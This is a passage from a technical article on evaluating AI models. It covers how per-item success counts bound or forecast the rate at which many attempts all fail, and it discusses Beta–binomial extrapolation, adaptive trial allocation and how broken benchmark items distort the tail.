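These examples prove that the counts alone cannot determine the tail, although a density with 65 ripples is hardly a plausible description of any benchmark. In practice, the range of tail values consistent with the counts can be modest. For the uniform distribution and 64 trials per item, Singh and Singh find that R(1,000) must lie between 0.091% and 0.111%, a spread of 22%.

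### Count laws that fit only one distribution

Some distributions of success counts are compatible with only one F, so they determine R(k) for every k. Two trials per item are enough to identify F for benchmark A, where pass^2 equals the square of the average success probability, and for benchmark B, where pass^2 equals the average success probability.

The two-task example from the first section, with p equal to 0.2 on some items and 0.8 on the others, needs four trials per item. The average of (p − 0.2)²·(p − 0.8)² is a combination of the first four moments, and here it equals zero. Since the product is positive for every other value of p, all the items must have one of those two values. By the same argument, 2r trials per item are always enough when p takes r different values, so a benchmark of 128 items would need at most 256 trials per item.

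All this requires exact moments, which no finite sample provides. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, came close to such a case with about 8,000 litters of dogs. They asked whether the chance that a puppy is male varies from litter to litter. The estimated first and second moments were 0.497 and 0.249, very close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if the chance were one half in every litter. These estimates rule out large variation but not small variation. If the chance were 0.45 in 5% of litters, 0.55 in another 5%, and one half in the rest, the second moment would rise only from 0.25 to 0.25025, too little to detect with this many litters.

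Evaluators who care only about a benchmark's own items, and who record which result came from which item, can treat each item's p as fixed. Different values of p give different chances of success, so every p is identified in the formal sense, even with one trial per item. Singh and Singh stress that this does not contradict their theorem, which concerns pooled counts from randomly drawn items.

The formal difference helps little in practice, because a single run of the evaluation still cannot distinguish very hard items from impossible ones. The main advantage of a fixed benchmark is that the evaluator can run more trials on the same items.

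### Recovering joint failure from two published numbers

Many publications give only average success and one value of pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also lists how many of its 507 business tasks each model failed every time, so it can be used to test how much those two numbers reveal. GPT-5.4 had an average success of 65.36% and passed 128 tasks in all 20 trials, so its pass^20 was 25.25%. If a reader knew only these two rates and treated them as exact, how often could GPT-5.4 fail all 20 trials of a randomly chosen task?

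R(20) is highest if as many tasks as possible are impossible and the others share a single value of p, which we can call a. If w is the share of tasks with p = a, the two published rates require

w·a = 0.6536 and w·a^20 = 0.2525.

Dividing one equation by the other gives a^19 = 0.386, so a is 0.951 and w is 0.687. The remaining 31.3% of tasks have p = 0, and all 20 copies fail on them. The other tasks add practically nothing to R(20), so it is 31.3%.

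At the other extreme, some tasks always succeed and the rest share one value, b. Let v be the share with p = b. The failure rates then give

v·(1 − b) = 0.3464 and v·(1 − b^20) = 0.7475.

The solution is b = 0.537 and v = 0.748. R(20) is now v·(1 − b)^20, or about 1.6 in 10 million.

We can prove that R(20) stays within these limits by using functions of the form α + β·p + γ·p^20, whose average over the tasks is the same for every F with the two published rates. With the right constants, such a function equals (1 − p)^20 at p = 0 and p = 0.951 and exceeds it everywhere else, so no compatible F can have an R(20) above 31.3%. A function that never exceeds (1 − p)^20 and equals it at p = 0.537 and p = 1 proves the lower limit in the same way.

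GPT-5.4 actually failed all 20 trials on 45 tasks, or 8.9%, in line with its published pass@20 of 91.12%. The same calculation for the four models compared earlier gives these ranges:

| Model | Lowest possible R(20) | Observed | Highest possible R(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.007% | 20.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00002% | 8.9% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.26% | 29.0% | 40.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.00006% | 6.1% | 38.1% |

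The upper limits are all a little below the failure rate of a single copy, so pass^20 barely tightens them. It raises the lower limit most for GPT-6 Astra, which always passed 45.6% of the tasks. Its average of 58.3% means it succeeded only about 23% of the time on the others, so 20 failures in a row on one of them are not so unlikely.

For GPT-5.4, the upper limit is still two million times the lower one. Using the benchmark's own pass^20 of 30.6%, which is biased, would change the range only slightly, to between 6 in 10 million and 32%. The benchmark's published counts of tasks with no successes are far more informative about joint failure than either version of pass^20.

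### Bounds from two trials per item

Liu applies the same technique to majority votes on yes-or-no questions, using average success and pass^2, which can be estimated from two calls per question. Liu proves that, for any number of votes, the highest and lowest possible accuracies are each attained by some F with at most three different values of p. The proof of each limit uses a quadratic function of p that lies entirely above or below the accuracy curve, just as α + β·p + γ·p^20 was used above.

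The accuracy of three votes is 3·E[p²] − 2·E[p³], so only the third moment is missing. The possible accuracies span 2m(1 − m)·ρ(1 − ρ), where m is average success and ρ is the correlation between two calls. This span is at most 12.5 percentage points. Three votes beat one, whatever the rest of F looks like, if and only if pairs of calls with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

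Liu tested the guarantee on two tasks. Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, and Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question. Liu calculated from two calls on each of 6,144 examples that a third vote would add at least 0.70 points of accuracy for Llama and 0.72 for Phi. With a third call on 1,024 of the examples, the observed gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guarantees held but were conservative, as expected, because they allow for the least favourable F as well as for sampling error.

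Liu's results are about votes, but the same two moments also limit joint failure. The lowest possible value of R(k) is

R(1)·(R(2)/R(1))^(k−1),

which means that each further copy fails as often as the second one did after the first had failed. Benchmark C follows this curve exactly. The highest possible value levels off at 1 − m²/pass^2, the largest share of impossible items that the two rates allow, which is the 4.7% of benchmark D. As k grows, the lower limit goes to zero and the upper one stays put. Two trials per item can therefore say a fair amount about three copies and very little about a hundred.

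### Predicting 1,000 trials from 16 or 64

Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem using the 10,000 trials per item that Brown and colleagues published. They treated each item's observed success rate as its true p and calculated the distribution of success counts that an evaluation with 16 or 64 trials per item would produce with an unlimited supply of such items. They then found every value of R(1,000) compatible with each of those count distributions.

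For an even number of trials n, n/2 + 1 values of p are enough to attain each limit. The distribution with the highest R(k) includes p = 0 and the one with the lowest includes p = 1, just as in the calculation for GPT-5.4. These were the results:

| Model and items | R(16) | R(1,000) in the data | Possible R(1,000) from 16 trials | Possible R(1,000) from 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
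| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

On the MATH problems, 16 trials leave R(1,000) uncertain by a factor of 183 for the smaller model and about 2,600 for the larger one. With 64 trials, the ranges are only 3% to 4% wide, even though 1,000 is almost 16 times 64. On the other two sets, 64 trials determine R(1,000) almost completely.

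These ranges leave out the sampling error that comes from having a limited number of MATH problems. With 128 problems, the share that fail all 16 trials has a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points, far more than the width of the 64-trial ranges.

The CodeContests figures also depend on the convention for handling problems with no successes. The model failed all 10,000 trials on 87 of the 140 problems, and the calculation treats these as impossible. Adding half a success and half a failure to every item's counts instead lowers R(1,000) from 71.3% to 67.8%. This 3.5-point drop is far larger than the supposed uncertainty at 64 trials, which is practically zero.

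### Why the width is hard to predict

Extrapolating from n trials to k is hard when an item's p is small enough that it usually fails all n trials but large enough that it could well succeed at least once in k. Suppose n = 16, k = 1,000 and p = 1/300. The item fails all 16 trials 95% of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible item, but it has only a 3.5% chance of failing all 1,000. The ambiguous range of p runs roughly from 1/k to 1/n. Items below this range will probably fail all k trials anyway, and items above it will usually succeed at least once in the evaluation.

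Singh and Singh show that the share of joint failure coming from items in the ambiguous range is a poor guide to how uncertain R(k) is. On GSM8K, with 64 trials, all of the joint failure at k = 1,000 comes from this range, yet the count law determines R(1,000) to more than 40 decimal places. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, only 16% of the joint failure comes from this range, but the possible values spread over 3%.

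The GSM8K failures all come from a single item with 13 successes in 10,000 trials. Every other item has a success rate above 0.2 and would almost never fail 64 times in a row. In an unlimited sample drawn from these items, those with 0, 1 or 2 successes would nearly all be copies of the hard one, and their relative numbers would determine its p. On MATH, several hard items with different values of p produce overlapping counts.

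The easy items also affect how wide the possible range is. Singh and Singh constructed a benchmark with nine hard items and 119 easy ones, and changed only the easy ones. R(1,000) stayed the same to 40 digits, and the share of failure from the ambiguous range stayed at 45%. When the easy items had success rates spread from 0.2 to 0.825, the width of the possible range from 16 trials was 26 times its lower limit. When their success rates were all between 0.45 and 0.6, the width was 0.94 times the lower limit. With 64 trials, the two widths differed by a factor of more than 10^16.

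A likely reason is that the same n moments have to describe both the easy and the hard items. The more spread out the easy items are, the more moments it takes to describe them, and the fewer are left to constrain the hard items. An analyst therefore can't tell from the hard items alone how safe an extrapolation is, and has to compute the range.

### A bound that always holds

When k is greater than n, R(k) is at most R(n), because k trials can all fail only if the first n do. For example, R(1,000) is at most R(20). This bound holds even without conditional independence, provided the first n trials behave like those in the evaluation.

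Singh and Singh also give a lower bound, for which conditional independence is necessary:

R(n)^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ R(n).

If X = (1 − p)^n is the probability that an item fails all n trials, then the probability that it fails all k trials is X^(k/n). Because k/n is at least 1, Jensen's inequality gives E[X^(k/n)] ≥ (E[X])^(k/n), where E is the average over items. The two sides are equal when every item has the same p.

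For GPT-5.4, where R(20) is 8.9%, the bounds put R(100) between 5 in a million and 8.9%. The lower bound soon becomes useless as k grows. The last two measured rates, R(n−1) and R(n), give a somewhat better one. Since the chance that the next copy fails never decreases as failures accumulate, R(k) is at least R(n)·(R(n)/R(n−1))^(k−n). This bound also eventually falls exponentially, as any lower bound must unless the counts prove that some items are impossible.

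Sampling error is easy to include because R(n) is the share of items with no successes. For 45 tasks out of 507, a standard 95% interval for a share has an upper limit of about 12%. If the 507 tasks are independent draws from a wider population, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that 20 or more copies of GPT-5.4 would all fail on at most about 12% of such tasks.

Making no assumption about the distribution's shape leads to a wide interval. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations of 128 MATH problems with 16 trials each, and every interval contained the true value. For Llama-3-8B, the true R(1,000) was 6.7% and the typical upper limit was 41.7%. For Llama-3-70B, the true value was 3.1% and the typical upper limit was 27.5%. The lower limits were below 1 in 10^37.

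A sharper method would use all the counts instead of only the zeros. The analyst would form a confidence region for the whole distribution of counts and collect every value of R(k) compatible with at least one distribution in that region. Singh and Singh describe this procedure but have not carried it out, so for now the available ranges are either narrow ones that ignore sampling error or wide ones that allow for it.

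### Rounding and sampling error

Even the moments that an evaluation determines can be hard to use, because converting a rounded pass@k curve into pass^k, or the reverse, magnifies the rounding errors. A reader with the per-item counts can avoid this by estimating each rate directly with the subset formulas.

The largest coefficient in the conversion grows from 184,756 for 20 trials to about 1.8 × 10^18 for 64, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Singh and Singh used a more stable algorithm that avoids raw powers of p, but at 16 digits it still failed on all four datasets with 32 or 64 trials. At 50 digits, it succeeded on only two of the four with 64 trials. Calculations with 120 and 300 digits agreed on every dataset.

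Calculating with more digits reduces rounding error but not sampling error. The nearly exact answer for GSM8K requires count shares known to dozens of decimal places, but a share estimated from a million items has a standard error of up to 0.0005, so it is accurate to only about three.

### How quickly estimates of F improve

In the 1960s the psychologist Frederic Lord studied how to recover F from a few trials per item. He worked with test scores, where each person has an unknown chance of answering a question correctly. More recent work measures the error of an estimated F by its *earth mover's distance* from the true one, which is the smallest average amount by which the items' values of p must shift to turn one distribution into the other.

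The simplest estimate is the histogram of observed success rates. Its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials per item, and adding items does not remove it. Tian and colleagues proved that matching the first n moments instead reduces the error to at most π/n, given enough items. They also proved that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), however many items are used, because distributions can share their first n moments and still differ. The theorem of Singh and Singh rests on the same fact. For 20 trials per item, the best guaranteed error is between 0.0125 and 0.157.

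The number of items needed can be very large, because errors in the moments are multiplied in the proof by 3^n, which is 59,049 for ten trials. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that these errors add less than 0.1 to the estimate's error would take about 600 trillion items. That is the worst case, and the method has done far better in practice. Tian and colleagues used it to estimate how the chance of a late departure varies across 25,156 flights. Their estimate used at most ten records per flight and closely matched the distribution calculated from the full data, which had at least 50 records per flight.

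Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied a method that is less affected by noise in the high moments. It chooses the F that makes the observed counts most probable. Its error is of order 1/n when n is small compared with the logarithm of the number of items M, and of order 1/√(n·log M) for larger n. In both cases, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They proved the result for larger n only up to roughly M^(2/9) trials, and conjecture that it extends to about M^(2/3). For a benchmark of 507 items, these limits are about 4 and 64 trials, ignoring constants.

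Maximum likelihood does not always determine F uniquely. Vinayak and colleagues point out that the best-fitting distribution of counts is unique, but that many choices of F can produce it. Two programs could therefore fit the same counts equally well and return estimates of F with different hard-item tails.

A small earth mover's distance also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of joint failure. Suppose 30% of the items are impossible, but an estimate puts them at p = 0.01. The error is only 0.003, well below the best guarantee possible with 20 trials per item. Yet the true chance that 1,000 copies all fail is at least 30%, while under the estimate those items add only about 1 in 80,000 to that chance.

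## Fitting an assumed shape: Beta models and their forecasts

Twenty trials per item leave very wide limits on how often 100 or 1,000 copies of a model all fail. To get a single number, analysts assume a shape for F, the distribution of success probabilities, and fit its parameters to the data. Most choose the Beta distribution because it has only two parameters and gives simple formulas.

### The Beta–binomial model

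The model assumes that each item's p comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that trials are conditionally independent. Averaging the chance of c successes in n trials, C(n,c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c), over the Beta distribution gives the chance of c successes on a random item:

P(c) = C(n,c) · B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β).

Here B(α, β) is the integral of p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) from 0 to 1.

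Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A numerical search finds the pair that maximizes the sum of log P(c) over all items. The number of trials, n, can differ between items, and items with no successes need no special treatment.

The fitted parameters then give both rates at any k, including k above n:

pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

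R(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next trial has the same outcome as all the earlier ones. For a random item, this chance is calculated as if the item started with α successes and β failures, and each new trial added one to the matching count.

### A worked example

A reader who has only two published rates can't fit a Beta distribution by maximum likelihood, but can find the one that reproduces both rates. On the 507 business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.36% of trials and passed all 20 trials on 25.25% of tasks (pass^20). The mean of the Beta distribution, α/(α + β), must therefore be 0.6536. With the mean fixed, pass^20 falls as α + β grows, and it reaches 25.25% when the sum is 1.016. This gives roughly Beta(0.66, 0.35).

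The formula for R(k) then gives an R(20) of 5.3%, or about 27 tasks on which all 20 copies fail. GPT-5.4 actually failed every trial on 45 tasks, or 8.9%.

Only the average and pass^20 in this calculation come from data. As the previous section showed, they are consistent with any R(20) between 0.00002% and 31.3%. The estimate of 5.3% also depends on assuming a Beta shape. Pass^20 depends almost entirely on tasks the model nearly always solves, so the estimate relies on the Beta shape to extrapolate from those tasks to the ones the model almost never solves.

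A small change to the assumed shape changes the forecast. Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible and the rest follow Beta(0.80, 0.36). The average and pass^20 are the same as before, but R(20) is 8.2%, much closer to the true value. At 1,000 copies, R(1,000) is 0.4% under the plain Beta and 5.1% under the version with impossible tasks.

The same two-number fit gives these results for the four models whose possible ranges appeared earlier:

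| Model | Fitted α and β | Forecast R(20) | Observed R(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.21, 0.10 | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66, 0.35 | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.10, 0.07 | 29.5% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.76, 0.56 | 5.7% | 6.1% |

These forecasts are respectable, given that they come from two numbers that barely measure joint failure directly. The forecasts for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are very close. The one for GPT-5.4 is too low by 40%, which is more than chance would explain. If the Beta were right, the number of tasks with no successes would typically be within about five of 27.

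### Fitting binned success rates

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the tail exponent b by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual items. The usual method fits a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log k.

Ten thousand trials per item are too few to show where between 0 and 0.0001 a very hard item's p lies, but the number of such items still helps fit the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of p into bins, counted the items in each, and chose the distribution whose share in every bin, including the lowest, best matched the counts. They also added a third parameter for the largest possible p, which was often far below 1.

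Using all the available data, this method and the straight-line fit gave similar exponents, and they agreed more closely for the Pythia models on mathematics problems than for the jailbreaking attacks. They differed more on small samples. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about ten times smaller. The straight-line fit needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many trials to match it.

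The synthetic data were constructed to follow a power law, so the test measures how efficiently the method estimates the exponent when a power law holds. It doesn't establish whether real items follow a power law below the lowest bin.

### From exponents to forecasts of pass@k

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) aims to forecast pass@k from a small number of trials. It gives four objections to fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales.

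Two of them are statistical. The estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on all come from the same trials, so they are not independent data points. For a single item with some successes and some failures, any one of these estimates determines all the others. The estimates also differ in precision. For an item with p = 0.1 and ten trials, the variance of the pass@10 estimate is 25 times that of the pass@1 estimate, but the regression weights them equally.

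The other two concern the power law. Some datasets may not follow one, and those that do may follow it only at large k. Suppose R(k) = 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.2. Up to k = 10, the second term accounts for at most 7% of the failures, so a fitted line will mostly track the first. By k = 10,000, the second term is 18 times the first, and extrapolating the first term alone would underestimate joint failure by a factor of almost 19.

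Kazdan and colleagues also criticise the binned fit. When they drew 10,000 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 trials for each, the binned fit put far too much weight on small values of p. They replace it with the Beta–binomial likelihood above, which uses the counts directly, without bins. They also derived a usable likelihood for the version with a largest possible p, but found that the extra parameter did not improve the forecasts.

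They tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts per item for CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with three to six models on each. They gave it between about 1 and 100 trials per item on average and used it to forecast pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000. Its forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. The binned fit consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, but Schaeffer and colleagues had designed it to estimate exponents and had not used it to extrapolate pass@k.

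The straight line did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. This comparison may be unfair to the power law. The regression, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, makes pass@k itself proportional to a power of k, so its predictions eventually exceed 1. Brown and colleagues instead fitted −log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b), which keeps pass@k below 1.

Mean squared error in pass@k can be small even when the forecast of joint failure is poor. In one simulation with 64 items, p was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method forecast pass@1,000 from four trials per item. Its mean squared error was 0.000017, compared with 0.030 for the binned fit. That is a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, but R(1,000) is only about 0.1% for such items, so the error was about four times the joint-failure rate itself. The simulation also favoured the method, because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution.

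### Giving hard items more trials

At large k, an item that succeeds a quarter of the time and one that succeeds three quarters of the time both have almost no chance of failing all k attempts. Kazdan and colleagues therefore spend most of their trials on hard items. They always give the next trial to the item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the item with the fewest attempts. After its first success, an item gets no more trials until every other item has succeeded once.

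They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator, the one that plugs observed success rates into the formula for pass@k. If the evaluator somehow knew every p, the best number of trials for an item would be proportional to

√(p·(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, the ideal design concentrates trials on items with p near 0.0005 and gives an item with p = 0.005 about 1/29 as many. The formula assigns no trials to an impossible item, but the practical rule keeps assigning it trials because nobody can know that it is impossible without trying it.

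In simulations, the rule helped most when a few very hard items were mixed with many easy ones, and it made little difference when most items were hard. In the 64-item simulation, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.000017 to 0.000006. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not isolate its benefit on the real datasets.

Adaptive allocation makes raw success rates misleading. If an evaluator stops sampling each item at its first success, the observed rate for an item with p = 0.5 averages 0.69. The Beta–binomial fit avoids this problem because the rule for choosing items depends only on past outcomes, so it only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve α or β.

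Allocating trials better cannot correct a wrong assumed shape, however. Kazdan and colleagues prove that as the number of trials grows, the fit converges on the Beta distribution that best describes the items' true success probabilities. They note that those probabilities may not follow a Beta distribution, so the forecast may differ from the true pass@k. Singh and Singh add that when the number of trials depends on earlier outcomes, the results no longer follow a single count distribution, so an analyst who doubts the Beta shape has to assess the allocation and the extrapolation together.

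### Five trials to predict sixty

Tironi and colleagues extended the approach to pass^k and allowed a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They chose the number of distributions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adding one only if it improved the fit enough to justify three more parameters. Fitting all four models, with one to four distributions, takes at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core.

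Their data cover 104 model-benchmark combinations, with 80 trials per item. They fitted the mixture to five trials per item and compared its forecasts for k = 60 with direct estimates from all 80. The baseline treated each observed success rate as the true p. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. "Combined" is the average of the errors in pass^60 and in the mean of pass@1 to pass@60.

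| Items | Combined, shortcut | Combined, mixture | Pass@60, shortcut | Pass@60, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four competitions, 30 problems each | 12.90 | 4.84 | 12.29 | 4.57 |
| Five competitions, 30 to 53 problems each | 14.77 | 6.55 | 8.82 | 3.77 |
| GPQA, 3,600 questions | 13.65 | 1.42 | 17.93 | 1.59 |

The gain is largest on GPQA, here a sample of questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. A likely reason is that this set has more questions, which helps to estimate α and β more precisely but does not reduce the shortcut's bias. Tironi and colleagues caution that the models and the difficulty also differ between the sets.

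The mixtures contributed little. A single Beta had the best BIC in 95% of all fits, and in every GPQA fit with five trials per question. With 35 or more trials per question, however, two or more components had the best BIC in 75% of the GPQA fits. The single Beta was selected at five trials partly because five trials contain too little information to reject it. Success counts from n trials determine only n moments of F, and a mixture of three Betas has eight parameters.

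Each forecast comes with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. For 20 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five trials per problem, every 95% interval contained the 80-trial estimate. But the intervals for pass@60 were 25 points wide on average. They also include uncertainty about which problems are drawn, while the comparison used the same problems throughout, so they were more likely to contain the estimate than 95% intervals normally are. The intervals also assume that the Beta shape is correct, so they do not include any error from a wrong shape.

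For k up to n, direct estimates are still more accurate. In these cases, the subset formula's average error in pass@k was 0.88, 0.68 and 0.10 points on the three collections, compared with 1.72, 1.68 and 0.20 for the mixture.

### One hard item among 127

Singh and Singh put the Beta–binomial model through the test described in the previous section, forecasting R(1,000) from the count law of a 64-trial evaluation. The reference values come from all 10,000 trials per item, with half a success and half a failure added to each item's counts:

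| Model and items | Reference R(1,000), with 95% interval | Beta forecast | Forecast divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% | 0.005 |

The first three forecasts are somewhat too high, and all lie above the reference interval. The GSM8K forecast is too low by a factor of about 210, and is below the interval's lower limit by a factor of more than 85.

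These errors arise because no Beta distribution both fits the data and gives the correct R(1,000). Sampling noise can't explain them, because the fit used exact count shares, and the search reached the same forecasts from five different starting points. The data were also sufficient, since 64 trials per item determine R(1,000) closely on all four sets.

One GSM8K problem with p near 0.0013 causes nearly all the failures, and the other 126 have p above 0.2. A Beta distribution has a single exponent, α, for its whole lower end, so the number of items near 0.2 also determines the number near 0.001. For example, Beta(1.5, 0.5), which has an average of 0.75, places 4% of items below p = 0.2 but only one in 50,000 below 0.0013. Its R(1,000) is 0.002%, close to the fitted forecast. Lowering α would put more items near zero, but it would also put more between 0.01 and 0.2, where the benchmark has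 none.

A likelihood-based fit is unlikely to result in that trade, because the hard problem is only one of the 127 items the fit has to describe.

A mixture could in principle give the hard problem its own component, but BIC might not select it. With 127 items, an extra component must raise the log-likelihood by about 7.3 to be selected. In the Beta(1.5, 0.5) illustration, isolating the hard problem would raise the log-likelihood by only about 1 before refitting the other items.

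Adaptive allocation would at least find the hard problem. Singh and Singh's design would run 8,128 trials, 64 on each of 127 items. Under the rule of Kazdan and colleagues, more than half of those trials would go to the hard problem, because it takes an average of 769 attempts to solve once. The evaluator would then know its p fairly well. But a single Beta fitted to the results would still count it as one item in 127 and smooth it out.

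The GSM8K forecast is by far the worst of the four at predicting how often a thousand attempts all fail, but it would look excellent by squared error, the measure that Kazdan and colleagues use. Pass@1,000 is 99.79% and the forecast is 99.999%, which gives a squared error of 0.000004. The Llama-3-70B forecast on MATH has a squared error almost 40 times larger, although its predicted failure rate is off by a factor of only 1.43. A forecaster concerned with coverage would still be right to prefer the GSM8K result.

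### What a forecast can support

The case for Beta models rests on tests in which an analyst hides most of the trials, makes a forecast from the rest, and compares it with the hidden results. The models have done well on such tests. Their errors of 6% to 43% at k = 1,000 are small compared with the ranges an analyst gets on the MATH problems from 16 trials per item without assuming a shape. Forecasts that accurate are useful for deciding how many attempts to pay for.

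However, a held-out test can check forecasts only at values of k for which enough trials exist. Tironi and colleagues could check k = 60 because they had 80 trials, and Kazdan and colleagues could check k = 1,000 because they had 10,000. They acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts at values of k several orders of magnitude higher. An accurate forecast at k = 60 is weak evidence of accuracy at k = 1,000,000, because items with p near one in a million barely affect pass@60 but may determine pass@1,000,000. Accurate forecasts on other benchmarks are not conclusive either, since the same method, applied to the same model, was off by a factor of 1.06 on CodeContests and 210 on GSM8K.

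Singh and Singh allow parametric forecasts but propose that evaluators keep three kinds of result separate. For k up to n, evaluators would report the direct estimate. For larger k, they would report the identified set, or a confidence region that also accounts for sampling error. They would present any model-based forecast as dependent on its assumptions and include its record on held-out data.

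For GPT-5.4 on the business tasks, such a report on 100 copies sharing one task might look like this:

| Kind of result | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate of R(20) | 8.9% |
| Limits on R(100) from R(20), assuming no shape | 0.0005% to 8.9% |
| Forecast of R(100), Beta matched to the average and pass^20 | 1.8% |
| Forecast of R(100), Beta matched to the average and R(20) | 4.3% |
| Forecast of R(100), Beta plus 5% impossible tasks | 5.9% |

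The limits don't include sampling error. The first forecast is the least trustworthy because its fit already missed R(20). The second matches R(20) but gives a pass^20 of about 32% instead of 25%. No single Beta fits all three published numbers, so the forecasts differ by a factor of three.

The evaluator could replace all three forecasts with a measurement by running at most 3,600 more trials. A task counts towards R(100) only if its first 100 trials all fail, and 462 of the 507 tasks have already had a success. Only the other 45 would need more trials, up to 80 each, stopping at the first success. The share of all 507 tasks still unsolved would then give the same direct estimate of R(100) as running 100 trials on every task, which would take 40,560 more trials.

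## When measured hard items mislead: broken tests, dependent runs and a different mix of tasks

Running the extra trials on GPT-5.4's 45 unsolved tasks would measure R(100) for that benchmark, under its scorer and test conditions. Applying the result to 100 copies of the model doing real work also assumes that the scorer is right, that the copies are as independent as the test trials, and that the work has the same mix of tasks. A small error in any of these assumptions can matter more as k grows.

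### Broken items in the tail

An item with a wrong answer key usually has a measured p of 0. If a share s of the items is broken in this way and the model would do as well on them as on the others, the measured joint failure rate is

s + (1 − s)·R(k),

where R(k) is the true rate. It levels off at s or higher, just as it would with a zero atom. Suppose 2% of items are broken and the true distribution is F(x) = x^0.3, the example used earlier for power-law tails:

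| Copies on one item | True R(k) | Measured R(k) | Share of measured joint failures due to broken items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5% | 24.1% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 59% |

Between 10,000 and a million copies, the measured curve falls as if the tail exponent were 0.17 instead of 0.3. Inverting it would greatly overestimate the number of very hard items.

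Errors that vary from trial to trial do much less harm. If a flaky test rejects 10% of correct answers at random, every p shrinks by a tenth. With this F, the joint failure rate at large k then rises by only about 3% of its value.

The 2% figure is optimistic for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required a particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description.

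Errors become more common further into the tail. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative. A 70-billion-parameter model gave the official label a probability below about 5% on 136 sentences, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Of the 45 labels given a probability below about 0.7%, 75% were wrong. These errors also misled a method that uses a model's predictions to choose which items to test. The allocation rule of Kazdan and colleagues would likewise keep assigning trials to broken items, so it makes sense to check the items with no successes first, which for GPT-5.4 means reading 45 tasks.

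Subtracting the share of broken items from R(k) can overcorrect, because models pass some of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. The best models reached an average success of 80.3%. The working tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points of that, so these models must pass the broken tasks at least a third of the time on average.

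Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and models may pass others from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the description, and in its reasoning the model recalled when the parameter had been added to the software.

A safer correction is to remove the faulty items and recompute every rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for the 50 airline tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, after Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's leaderboard for the remaining 26 tasks, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

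If p had been 0 on all 24 faulty tasks, R(k) on the full set could never have fallen below 48%. On the clean tasks, with five runs each, the best agent succeeded in 83.1% of trials (108 of 130). With only 22 failures, it could have failed all five runs on at most four clean tasks, or 15%.

Removing the faulty tasks raised average success substantially, but it did not reliably make agents more consistent from run to run. This is partly to be expected, because an agent that fails a broken task every time is perfectly consistent on it.

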